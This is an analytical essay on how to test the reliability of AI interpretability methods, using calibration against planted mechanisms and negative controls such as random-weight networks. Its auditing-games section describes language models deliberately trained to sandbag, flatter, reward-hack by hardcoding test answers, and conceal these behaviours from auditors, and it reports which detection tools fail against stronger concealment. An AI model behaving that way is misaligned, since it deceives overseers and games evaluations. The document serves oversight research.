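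Durán and Jongsma responded that users can add indicators and order them, and that some reviewers had mistaken their view for a single fixed recipe. Thomas Grote had suggested measuring how uncertain a system's outputs are, and they accepted this as a further indicator, though not as sufficient by itself. They agreed with Grote and with Véliz and colleagues that nobody has settled how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions. They agreed with Lang that doctors needn't be programmers, but they expect doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

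The response doesn't address Mishra's point about types of opacity, and its flexibility leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, a question Durán later conceded he couldn't fully answer. One auditor might approve a sparse autoencoder because it reconstructs activations well, while another rejects it because its features don't transfer, and the framework gives no way to decide which of them is right. The expectation placed on doctors is also harder to meet in interpretability, because doctors know roughly what a reasonable diagnosis looks like, but hardly anyone knows what a reasonable description of an activation looks like apart from the text that produced it.

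### What the record is a record of

A reliabilist must say which process has the good record, but the process behind any single belief can be described in many ways. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, called the generality problem, with the example of a man who looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. His belief came from perception, from vision, and from using vision to recognise a maple in good light, and each of these is right at a different rate. Goldman had already noticed that a process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

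Language models make it harder to choose how to describe the process, because their outputs also depend on training data, human feedback, retrieved documents, tools and prompts, as *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out. The natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right much more often about themes than about details, so how reliable a reader's process of believing its explanations looks depends on whether the description specifies the kind of claim.

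The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies to the generality problem. Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories of justification have a version of the same problem, which may be true but doesn't help an auditor. Erik Olsson suggests that ordinary people settle on a middle level of description, such as "vision". An experiment by Martin Jönsson gives this some support, since people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on the verbs for how they did it. But people have no ordinary vocabulary for swapping activations between two runs of a network. Jack Lyons proposes that the right description includes the whole algorithm and every variable that affects its working in a lawlike way, as lighting does for vision. His proposal carries over best to interpretability methods, where the variables would include the target model, the layer, the kind of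 claim and the settings.

Precise descriptions leave few cases to learn from, though. If a tool has found nine of ten flaws of the relevant kind, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to over 99%. A record of 900 out of 1,000 flaws of all kinds puts the average rate between 88% and 92%, but the tool may still miss nearly every flaw of one kind. There seems to be no general rule for how broad a record should be, but researchers can fix the description before they see the results, which *Grounding Without Corrective Control* regards as necessary for reliabilists and their rivals alike. Otherwise they can pick whichever description makes the method look best.

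The same choice arises when hospitals compare doctors with a diagnostic system. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that the result may differ between the whole population, the local community, a protected group and patients with one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these groups.

Records also go out of date. Hatherley describes how a diagnostic system can get worse when a hospital changes its record-keeping software, or when a celebrity's illness brings in many new patients. Developers retrain systems to deal with this, but a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update may then get two different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't guaranteed to be better. An interpretability method's record can go out of date when either the method or its target model changes. A natural language autoencoder, for example,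 starts as a copy of its target model, so when developers update the target, auditors must either keep an autoencoder built for the old version or train a new one that has no record.

### Whether assessing reliability requires interpretability

A method can have a good record for a bad reason. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its positive and negative examples came from different image collections, and it learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if such a model stayed accurate in practice, its users wouldn't know that its outputs were correct, because knowledge requires a belief that couldn't easily have been wrong.

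In interpretability, Li and colleagues found that a describer could do well on benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals. A reliabilist can reply, as Mishra does in Vandenburgh's account, that a method's succeeding for bad reasons matters only if it causes errors in practice. This reply is good when new cases resemble the old ones. But a describer that works from the text alone will fail when a model's internal state differs from what the text suggests, and those are the cases auditors most want to find.

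Durán now defines reliability as a propensity to be right, which covers more than past cases. On that definition, a method's record is only evidence of its reliability, and judging whether the method will also be right in new cases requires some idea of what it responds to.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that a model's reliability cannot be plausibly assessed unless the model is interpretable. A success rate on test data is a good estimate only if future cases resemble the test cases, and data alone cannot establish that. To estimate a model's possible error, scientists also have to decide which rival models to take seriously. They can do this for a physical theory because it makes few assumptions and applies under stated, measurable conditions. A deep network's assumptions may include billions of parameters, and its developers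 almost never state measurable conditions under which it applies.

If this is right, it seems to be a problem for anyone who wants to trust interpretability methods on their record, since assessing the record would itself require interpretability. But Scorzato uses "interpretability" to mean the simplicity of all the assumptions that determine a model's outputs. He explicitly doesn't require anyone to follow the internal steps, which nobody can do for most modern scientific calculations either. He also concludes only that complex assumptions make an assessment less plausible, not impossible, and he exempts cases where somebody checks each output independently, as chemists do with candidate drugs.

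So Scorzato's argument doesn't fully restore premise 4, but it does show that anyone who relies on a method's record must know something about the record's limits. Those limits are easier to learn for LIME, which fits a weighted sum by a short, public procedure, than for a language model that writes descriptions. Even for LIME they aren't easy to learn, because how well the sum fits depends on the network as well as the procedure.

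### Carrying a record from one population to another

Durán calls some algorithms only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, although some of the claims for it were inflated, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

A method's record on one set of models may not carry over to another, even if the method works equally well on both. Suppose a tool detects 90% of models with a hidden flaw and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results when auditors run it on 1,000 models from a test set, where half are flawed, and on 1,000 models in ordinary use, where 2% are flawed.

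| | Test set | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 500 | 20 |
| Sound models | 500 | 980 |
| Flawed models flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Sound models flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |

Alarms are much less trustworthy in ordinary use because there are so many more sound models to flag by mistake. If a share p of the models is flawed, the chance that an alarm is right is

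0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

This reaches one half only when 10% of the models are flawed.

The last two rows illustrate the generality problem. "The tool's verdicts" are right 90% of the time in both populations, but "the tool's alarms" are not, and an auditor deciding whether to withdraw a model needs the figure for alarms. The overall figure can also mislead. A tool that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the models in ordinary use and would find nothing. Vandenburgh makes the same point about a disease that affects 2% of patients: almost any model that rarely reports the disease will look reliable.

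The invented tool is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 2% to 15.5%, which is a good reason to examine a model more closely, and 882 of the 884 models that pass are sound. But an alarm alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model. Wu and Zhang's photographs had a similar imbalance, since about 730 of the 1,850 showed people who were wanted or convicted. Even if their network were right about 95% of each group, only about 16% of its accusations would be correct in a population where one person in a hundred was wanted or convicted.

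Developers should therefore report a tool's detection rate and false alarm rate separately, because a single accuracy figure can't be adjusted for a population where the flaw is more or less common. Users then have to estimate how common the flaw is, which is usually what they want the tool to find out. They can still work out a range. If between 1% and 10% of models are flawed, between 8% and 50% of the tool's alarms are correct.

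If 2% of models are flawed, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.2% for 90% of alarms to be correct. To show with the usual 95% confidence that they had done so, they would have to test the method on about 1,500 sound models and get no false alarms.

All of this assumes that the tool also detects 90% of flaws in ordinary use. If it catches only half of natural flaws because those in the test set were easier to find, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 15.5% to about 9%. Users can't discover this from the test results, even if they adjust for how common flaws are. They need evidence that the flaws in the test set resemble the ones they are looking for.

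## Testing methods on models whose workings are known

An auditor who tests a tool on deliberately planted flaws is using them as stand-ins for the flaws that matter. Physicists do much the same when they calibrate an instrument, and their dispute over Weber's gravitational-wave detector was partly about how closely a stand-in has to resemble the real signal.

### Calibrating an instrument

The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks calibration breaks the experimenters' regress, in which physicists need a good detector to find the right result and the right result to recognise a good detector. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, quotes his definition of calibration as "the use of a surrogate signal to standardize an instrument", which means testing the instrument on a signal whose properties are already known before using it on an unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's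 *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which separates light into wavelengths. Hydrogen emits a well-known pattern of wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the spectrometer reproduces this pattern, physicists have more reason to believe its readings for an unfamiliar substance, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to doubt them. Because the spectrometer can fail, this test avoids the mistake of the driver who checks her petrol gauge against itself.

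Nobody could supply a gravitational wave of known strength, so physicists sent pulses of acoustic energy into the aluminium bars. Weber's critics detected the pulses with high efficiency in six experiments, but Weber's apparatus missed them. The algorithm he used to search his data was probably at fault, because his critics also missed the pulses when they used it. Weber had suggested that real waves might produce longer pulses than expected, which his algorithm would detect better. The critics also searched for long pulses and found none. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, which had other faults, including a programming error that generated false coincidences between his two detectors.

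Collins objects that calibration assumes the unknown signal acts on the instrument in the same way as the known one. This assumption is trivial for a voltmeter, since "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage!", but substantial for a wave that nobody has ever detected. Franklin replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is atypical. He argues that in most experiments the stand-in signal is clearly adequate, and that where its adequacy is unclear, physicists work hard to show it. In a joint 2016 publication, Collins accepted that such arguments are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon but denied that they are sufficient when the dispute is deep.

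Interpretability looks more like the gravitational-wave case than the voltmeter case, since researchers have no standard sample of deception to test probes on. Failing a calibration test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. A tool that misses an easy, known signal probably won't find a faint, unknown one, but a tool that finds the known signal may still miss the real one, because the two may differ. Boyd adds that calibration always relies on earlier procedures, and that physicists stop this regress by adopting tentative assumptions, which they may have to revise after later results.

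### Known important inputs

The simplest standard for checking an explanation is a known list of the inputs that matter. To obtain one, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated grey images, 64 pixels square, with T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks on noisy backgrounds. In the easiest task, a T near the top left marked one class and an L near the bottom right marked the other. In a harder one, the shapes could appear anywhere and at any quarter turn. In another, both shapes appeared in every image, and the class depended on whether they differed from the background in the same direction, both lighter or both darker. The correct heat map highlights the pixels of the shapes.

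Clark and colleagues trained three kinds of model, ranging from a single layer to a convolutional network, the usual design for images. They ran sixteen attribution methods on the models that classified at least 80% of pictures correctly. For comparison, they made heat maps without the model, using two edge detectors, random numbers and the picture itself.

The attribution methods often did no better than these baselines. When the background was smooth, blotchy noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them on the moving shapes and on the task with two shapes. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to handle suppressors, did best on the two-shape task but worse when the shapes moved. Models with similar accuracy could also produce very different heat maps.

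Some of this failure comes from how the benchmark defines a correct answer. Clark and colleagues count an input as important only if it is associated with the class. In noise smoothed into blotches, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the model can use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate how much noise to subtract from a pixel inside it. The outside pixel is a suppressor, like x2 in the two-input rule. A heat map that highlights it may describe the model correctly and still score lower. Most methods did better on unsmoothed noise, so the worst scores probably exaggerate how badly the methods describe the model. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs could be too strict and lead people to reject a method that suits its purpose.

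Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided this ambiguity by constructing both the model and the data. Each of their models is a sum of known functions, so they know how much each function adds to the output. Suppose the model is x1·x2 + 3·x3, and the inputs are 2, 5 and 4. The product of x1 and x2 contributes 10 and x3 contributes 12. LIME and SHAP give one score per input, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the scores for x1 and x2 before comparing them with the 10. Scores of 6, 4 and 12 would be correct, while 6, 9 and 7 would be wrong because the first two add up to 15, even though all three still add up to the model's output of 22.

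They tested five explainers on 2,000 such models. SHAP came closest to the truth, but every explainer became less accurate as the models gained more inputs, more interactions between inputs, and more inputs in each interaction. They also trained additive models on real data and measured the error on a scale where 0 means the scores point in exactly the right direction. On credit data, LIME's error was 0.949 for one type of model and 0.193 for a neural network, while SHAP's was 0.003 and 0.001. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049. An explainer's scores could add up to the right output and still be assigned to the wrong inputs.

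Even when a model's workings are fully known, researchers must choose what counts as a correct explanation. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) criticised a rival benchmark that treated the gradient as the correct explanation. If a model includes the term 10 − x and x is 3, the gradient is −1, but the term adds 7 to the output. A method that correctly reported this contribution would be marked wrong.

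SHAP does much better in this study than attribution methods generally do on the Tetris pictures. Possible reasons are that the answer key describes the model and that the pictures have 4,096 pixels while most of these models have few inputs. These two studies aren't enough to separate the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer infer that methods that struggle with additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on typical neural networks, which contain more interactions. Zhong and colleagues' results on language models with hidden rules are a little more encouraging, because gradient-based attribution sometimes improved predictions slightly.

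### Networks built around a known circuit

To check a claim about a circuit, researchers need a network whose internal workings they already know. The tool Tracr can provide one by compiling a short program into a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But most of the resulting network's weights and activations are zero, unlike a trained network's, and a method might do unusually well or badly on it for that reason alone.

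Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used compiled programs as templates for training more ordinary networks:

1. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new network.
2. They run the network on two inputs and copy the component's activation from one run into the other. They do the same in the compiled program, and train the network until the outputs agree.
3. They also swap activations in components that have no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes.

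Earlier researchers had left out the last step. A network trained to follow a program that calculates 3x + 2 could therefore give perfect answers and pass the swapping test while an unassigned component affected its output, and the answer key would be wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until they passed both kinds of swap on every held-out input.

The collection has 86 networks. All but one come from compiled programs, and the other performs a heavily studied task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues used part of the collection to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and drops those that make little difference, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The same comparison had been much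 less clear on networks whose true circuits were not known. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version of it rivalled ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues also checked that their stand-ins were adequate, as Franklin would ask. The weights of their networks were distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's were. In 11 randomly selected tasks, they disabled the components that ACDC rejected, and the effects on accuracy matched those in normally trained networks more closely than Tracr's did. This is good evidence that their networks are better stand-ins than Tracr's, though they are still tiny and each does a single task. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of the comparison because the networks have so few features that the features don't need to share neurons.

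Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that combines one network of this kind with four ordinary language models, the largest of which has 8 billion weights. Its tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For the network with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues can check whether a method picks out the right connections. For the other four they use a faithfulness score:

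(circuit's score − empty model's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty model's score)

Each score measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another when activations from a different input replace everything outside the circuit. If the full model scores 5, the model with everything replaced scores 1, and the circuit scores 4, the circuit recovers 3 of the 4 points between the first two scores, so its faithfulness is 0.75. A method could get a good result by choosing a convenient circuit size, so faithfulness is calculated at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One summary of these results favours circuits that perform the task well, and another favours circuits that behave like the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer.

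Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. For the four ordinary models, however, the benchmark has no known correct answers. It compares methods using a common score, which needs justification, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of score is perfect.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can locate a particular piece of information, such as which of four options a model has chosen. Researchers change the information at the location the method gives and check whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search did best, but it trains on examples of the information it is meant to locate, so it suits a researcher with a definite hypothesis better than an auditor without one. This training could explain why it outperformed sparse autoencoder features, but not why those features did no better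 than plain neurons, which don't have that advantage.

Other researchers soon improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Methods that could learn more complicated, nonlinear relations were substantially better at locating information.

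### Hidden behaviours that auditors must find

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and another group has to find the behaviour without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a high training score by unintended means and to conceal this, and three of four teams of auditors discovered the objective. Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only query the models couldn't identify them. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors of the model from the first game with AI agents.

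Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach on a much larger scale. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them to conceal it. One procedure used only examples of good concealment, and a tougher one also penalised disclosure. The two ways of teaching a behaviour and the two ways of training concealment gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

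The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most useful additions didn't look inside the model. One has the model continue a piece of raw text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third makes it begin its reply with chosen words. By themselves, these didn't improve on chat alone, with success rates of about 35%. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for them, the rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, respectively.

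The interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a technique that decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one, and two ways of steering the model's activations. How much they helped depended on the way Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Effect of adding an interpretability tool (average of five) |
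|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples only | Almost no change |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | 3.8 points worse |

A tool can lower the agent's success rate by distracting it. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the best of the five, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

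Sparse autoencoders helped considerably in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. But it did so in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't look inside the model. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would work on an unfamiliar model.

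These numbers depend on the agent as well as the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. Sparse autoencoders found features for the format of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the tool itself, though they say this may change as agents become more capable. Their answer key also covers only what each model does, since nobody knows which components produce the flattery. An agent's success or failure therefore does not establish whether its account of the model's insides is true.

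### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Collins's rejoinder applies to all of these tests, and it is hard to answer because interpretability researchers don't know what mechanism a normally trained network has learned. If they force a network to learn a particular mechanism, they don't know whether normal training would have produced anything similar.

The usual worry is that planted mechanisms are too easy to find, and some direct evidence supports it. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An AI agent that compared activations before and after such training inferred what the training was about much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. Ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once, so a flaw that arises there probably stands out much less.

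Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in the same underlying model throughout, yet the tools' average success rate varied with the training method. It was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviours from documents and received the gentler concealment training, and 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and received the tougher kind. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. If changing the planting method makes this much difference, success rates could easily differ as much between planted and natural flaws.

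The best-performing tool shows how a method can score well because of the way the test models were trained. With a helper model supplying the prompts, an agent using the tool for continuing raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had been trained on documents and received the gentler concealment training. Those models had recently been trained on 40,000 documents about the behaviour, so a tool that gets them to write documents is well placed to recover that material. If a model had learned to flatter people because users rated flattery highly, there would be no such documents to recover. Having the model write the user's next message worked in a similar way for the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations.

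Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while a model with an accidental flaw may not have learned to conceal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian, a behaviour nobody had planted. The tool's descriptions suggested a cause, which the researchers confirmed by finding the mismatched examples in the training data. Such cases avoid the problem of whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones, but they are rare, and people are more likely to report the ones where the tool was right.

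The confirmation in that case came from training examples that anyone could read, not from a standard signal. *Calibrating Chromatography*, a 2022 paper on the history of chemistry, finds a similar pattern in Mikhail Tswett's use of a new technique to study chlorophyll in the early twentieth century. It argues that he showed the technique was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to facts that chemists already accepted, without a theory of how it worked or a standard calibration. This established its reliability only for that special case. Similarly, an interpretability method that has traced one fault to bad training data deserves some trust for faults of that kind, but much less for a model that conceals its aims.

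Researchers who rely on planted mechanisms can at least learn what their results depend on. Boyd describes how Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, thinks about calibrating a caliper. People can adjust its scale to match a block of known width, but they get more accurate readings if they also model what affects them, such as the object's temperature and surface roughness. Similarly, researchers could measure how a tool's detection rate varies with the planting method, the size of the model and the amount of concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues have made a start, though with only two ways of planting and two of concealing, on one main base model. They say nobody knows which version best resembles the models that auditors will face, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Even a tool that works on all of them might fail on natural flaws, and one that works on only one kind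 shouldn't be trusted on others.

More realistic planting wouldn't show how often a tool raises a false alarm. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent's ten guesses counted as a success if at least one was right, no matter how wrong the others were.

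## Testing methods on models with nothing to find

A tool that reported a flaw in every model would find every planted flaw, so a good score on planted flaws means little until somebody has also run the tool on models without any. Scientists call this a negative control. Before a laboratory relies on a blood test for a virus, it runs the test on samples without the virus, and a positive result there shows that something is wrong with the test. Interpretability researchers can likewise run their whole procedure on a null model, which lacks the mechanism they are looking for, and check whether the procedure still produces an explanation.

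The most common null model is a copy of the network with random weights. We know without using an interpretability method that this copy has learned nothing, because it was never trained. So the regress of checks can end here, as it can with planted mechanisms, and random weights are far easier to produce.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known negative control comes from brain imaging. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes scanning a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner estimates activity in thousands of small blocks called voxels. The researchers looked for voxels that were more active during the photographs than during the rests between them, with a threshold that one in a thousand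 inactive voxels would pass by chance. They found a cluster of such voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

The scanner was working properly, but the analysis did not account for the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of one in a thousand should flag about 130 even when there is no brain activity. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for this, no active voxels remained. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, yet about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

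*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from 2018, with every weight replaced by a random number. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expected that doing so would remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon.

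They also trained a probe on the same activations, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests helps less here. The probe probably succeeded because a random network still processes a word such as "superb" in much the same way each time it appears, so the probe can detect traces of the word. The paper lists published cases in which heat maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm also gave plausible results on random networks.

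### Heat maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already run negative controls on heat maps for image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and measured how much each method's heat map changed. In the other, they shuffled the training images' labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a method gives the same heat map with and without either change, the map can't be explaining what the network learned.

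The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards through the network and discards negative values, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, as did a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. People could still make out a bird in these maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remains visible because both methods use the pixel values to calculate the scores. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness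 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a random network gives them gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −4. Multiplying gives scores of 0, 0, 1.8 and −3.2, so the dark background stays blank and the object stands out almost regardless of the gradients.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can learn a task itself, so its success may reveal more about the probe than about the target model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by training probes on two tasks, using activations from the same language model, ELMo. The real task was to label each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the accuracies on the two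 tasks selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

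Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when probe accuracy is nearly the same on both. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned.

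*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, reached 74.48% on random labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The criticism seems fair, because no probe could look up a word's label unless the activations identified the word. Selectivity is more useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations than for ranking very different kinds of probe.

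### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can produce readable features from networks that have learned nothing, even though nobody trains them to find a particular property. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of them. In some versions they randomised everything except the trained word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the network's input. In others they randomised the word vectors too. As a further control, they gave each word in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared.

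The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature in the usual way, then used the label to judge which words in other examples activated it. In the larger models, labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained networks, while the control with changing word vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

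Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. One feature in a fully random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something. In the trained models, by contrast, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features also had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect learned computation, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

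Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons, on a one-layer language model and on models that play chess, in which autoencoders distinguished trained from random networks. Ordinary text may be a harder case because it already has the structure that autoencoders are designed to find, since it contains many words that each appear rarely. Simple simulations suggested that a random network can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

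### Turning the demonstration into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test that researchers can use with almost any method:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy or the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. Choose a kind of null model and make B copies of it, each with a new random draw.
3. Run the whole method on the trained model and on every copy.
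4. Count the copies, k, that score at least as high as the trained model, and calculate p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + B).

Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on the trained model, and 2 of 20 random copies score 0.80 or more. Then p is (2 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.14, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. The added 1 counts the trained model itself. If it were no different from the copies, each of the 21 models would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained model would come first by chance 1 time in 21. A test with 20 copies therefore can't give a p-value below 1/21, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. With 100 copies the limit is about 0.0099. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) describes the same limit in a study with six comparisons per question. The smallest possible p-value there was 1/7, so no result could have been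 significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Twenty copies are therefore enough for one planned test but too few for a search across layers. BERT has 12 layers, and someone who tests each of them has to allow for 12 chances of a lucky result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which gives about 0.0042 and requires at least 239 copies. This may take little compute for a linear probe, but testing a sparse autoencoder this way would mean training a new one on every copy.

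The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each.

| Property | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million weights | Much better | Final layers better |

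For the places, the random copies kept the trained word vectors. A probe on these vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. Most of the location information the probe found was therefore already in the word vectors.

### Choosing the null model

The comparison with random copies of BERT shows whether training added something, and the comparison with Pythia's trained word vectors shows whether the later layers did. Researchers can build many kinds of null, and a method can do better than one but not another.

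| Null | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guessing | Only how common each answer is | The activations carry some information about the property |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input | Training added something |
| Random layers above trained word vectors | The word vectors as well | The trained layers added something |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | The activations are related to the labels, and the probe isn't just fitting noise |
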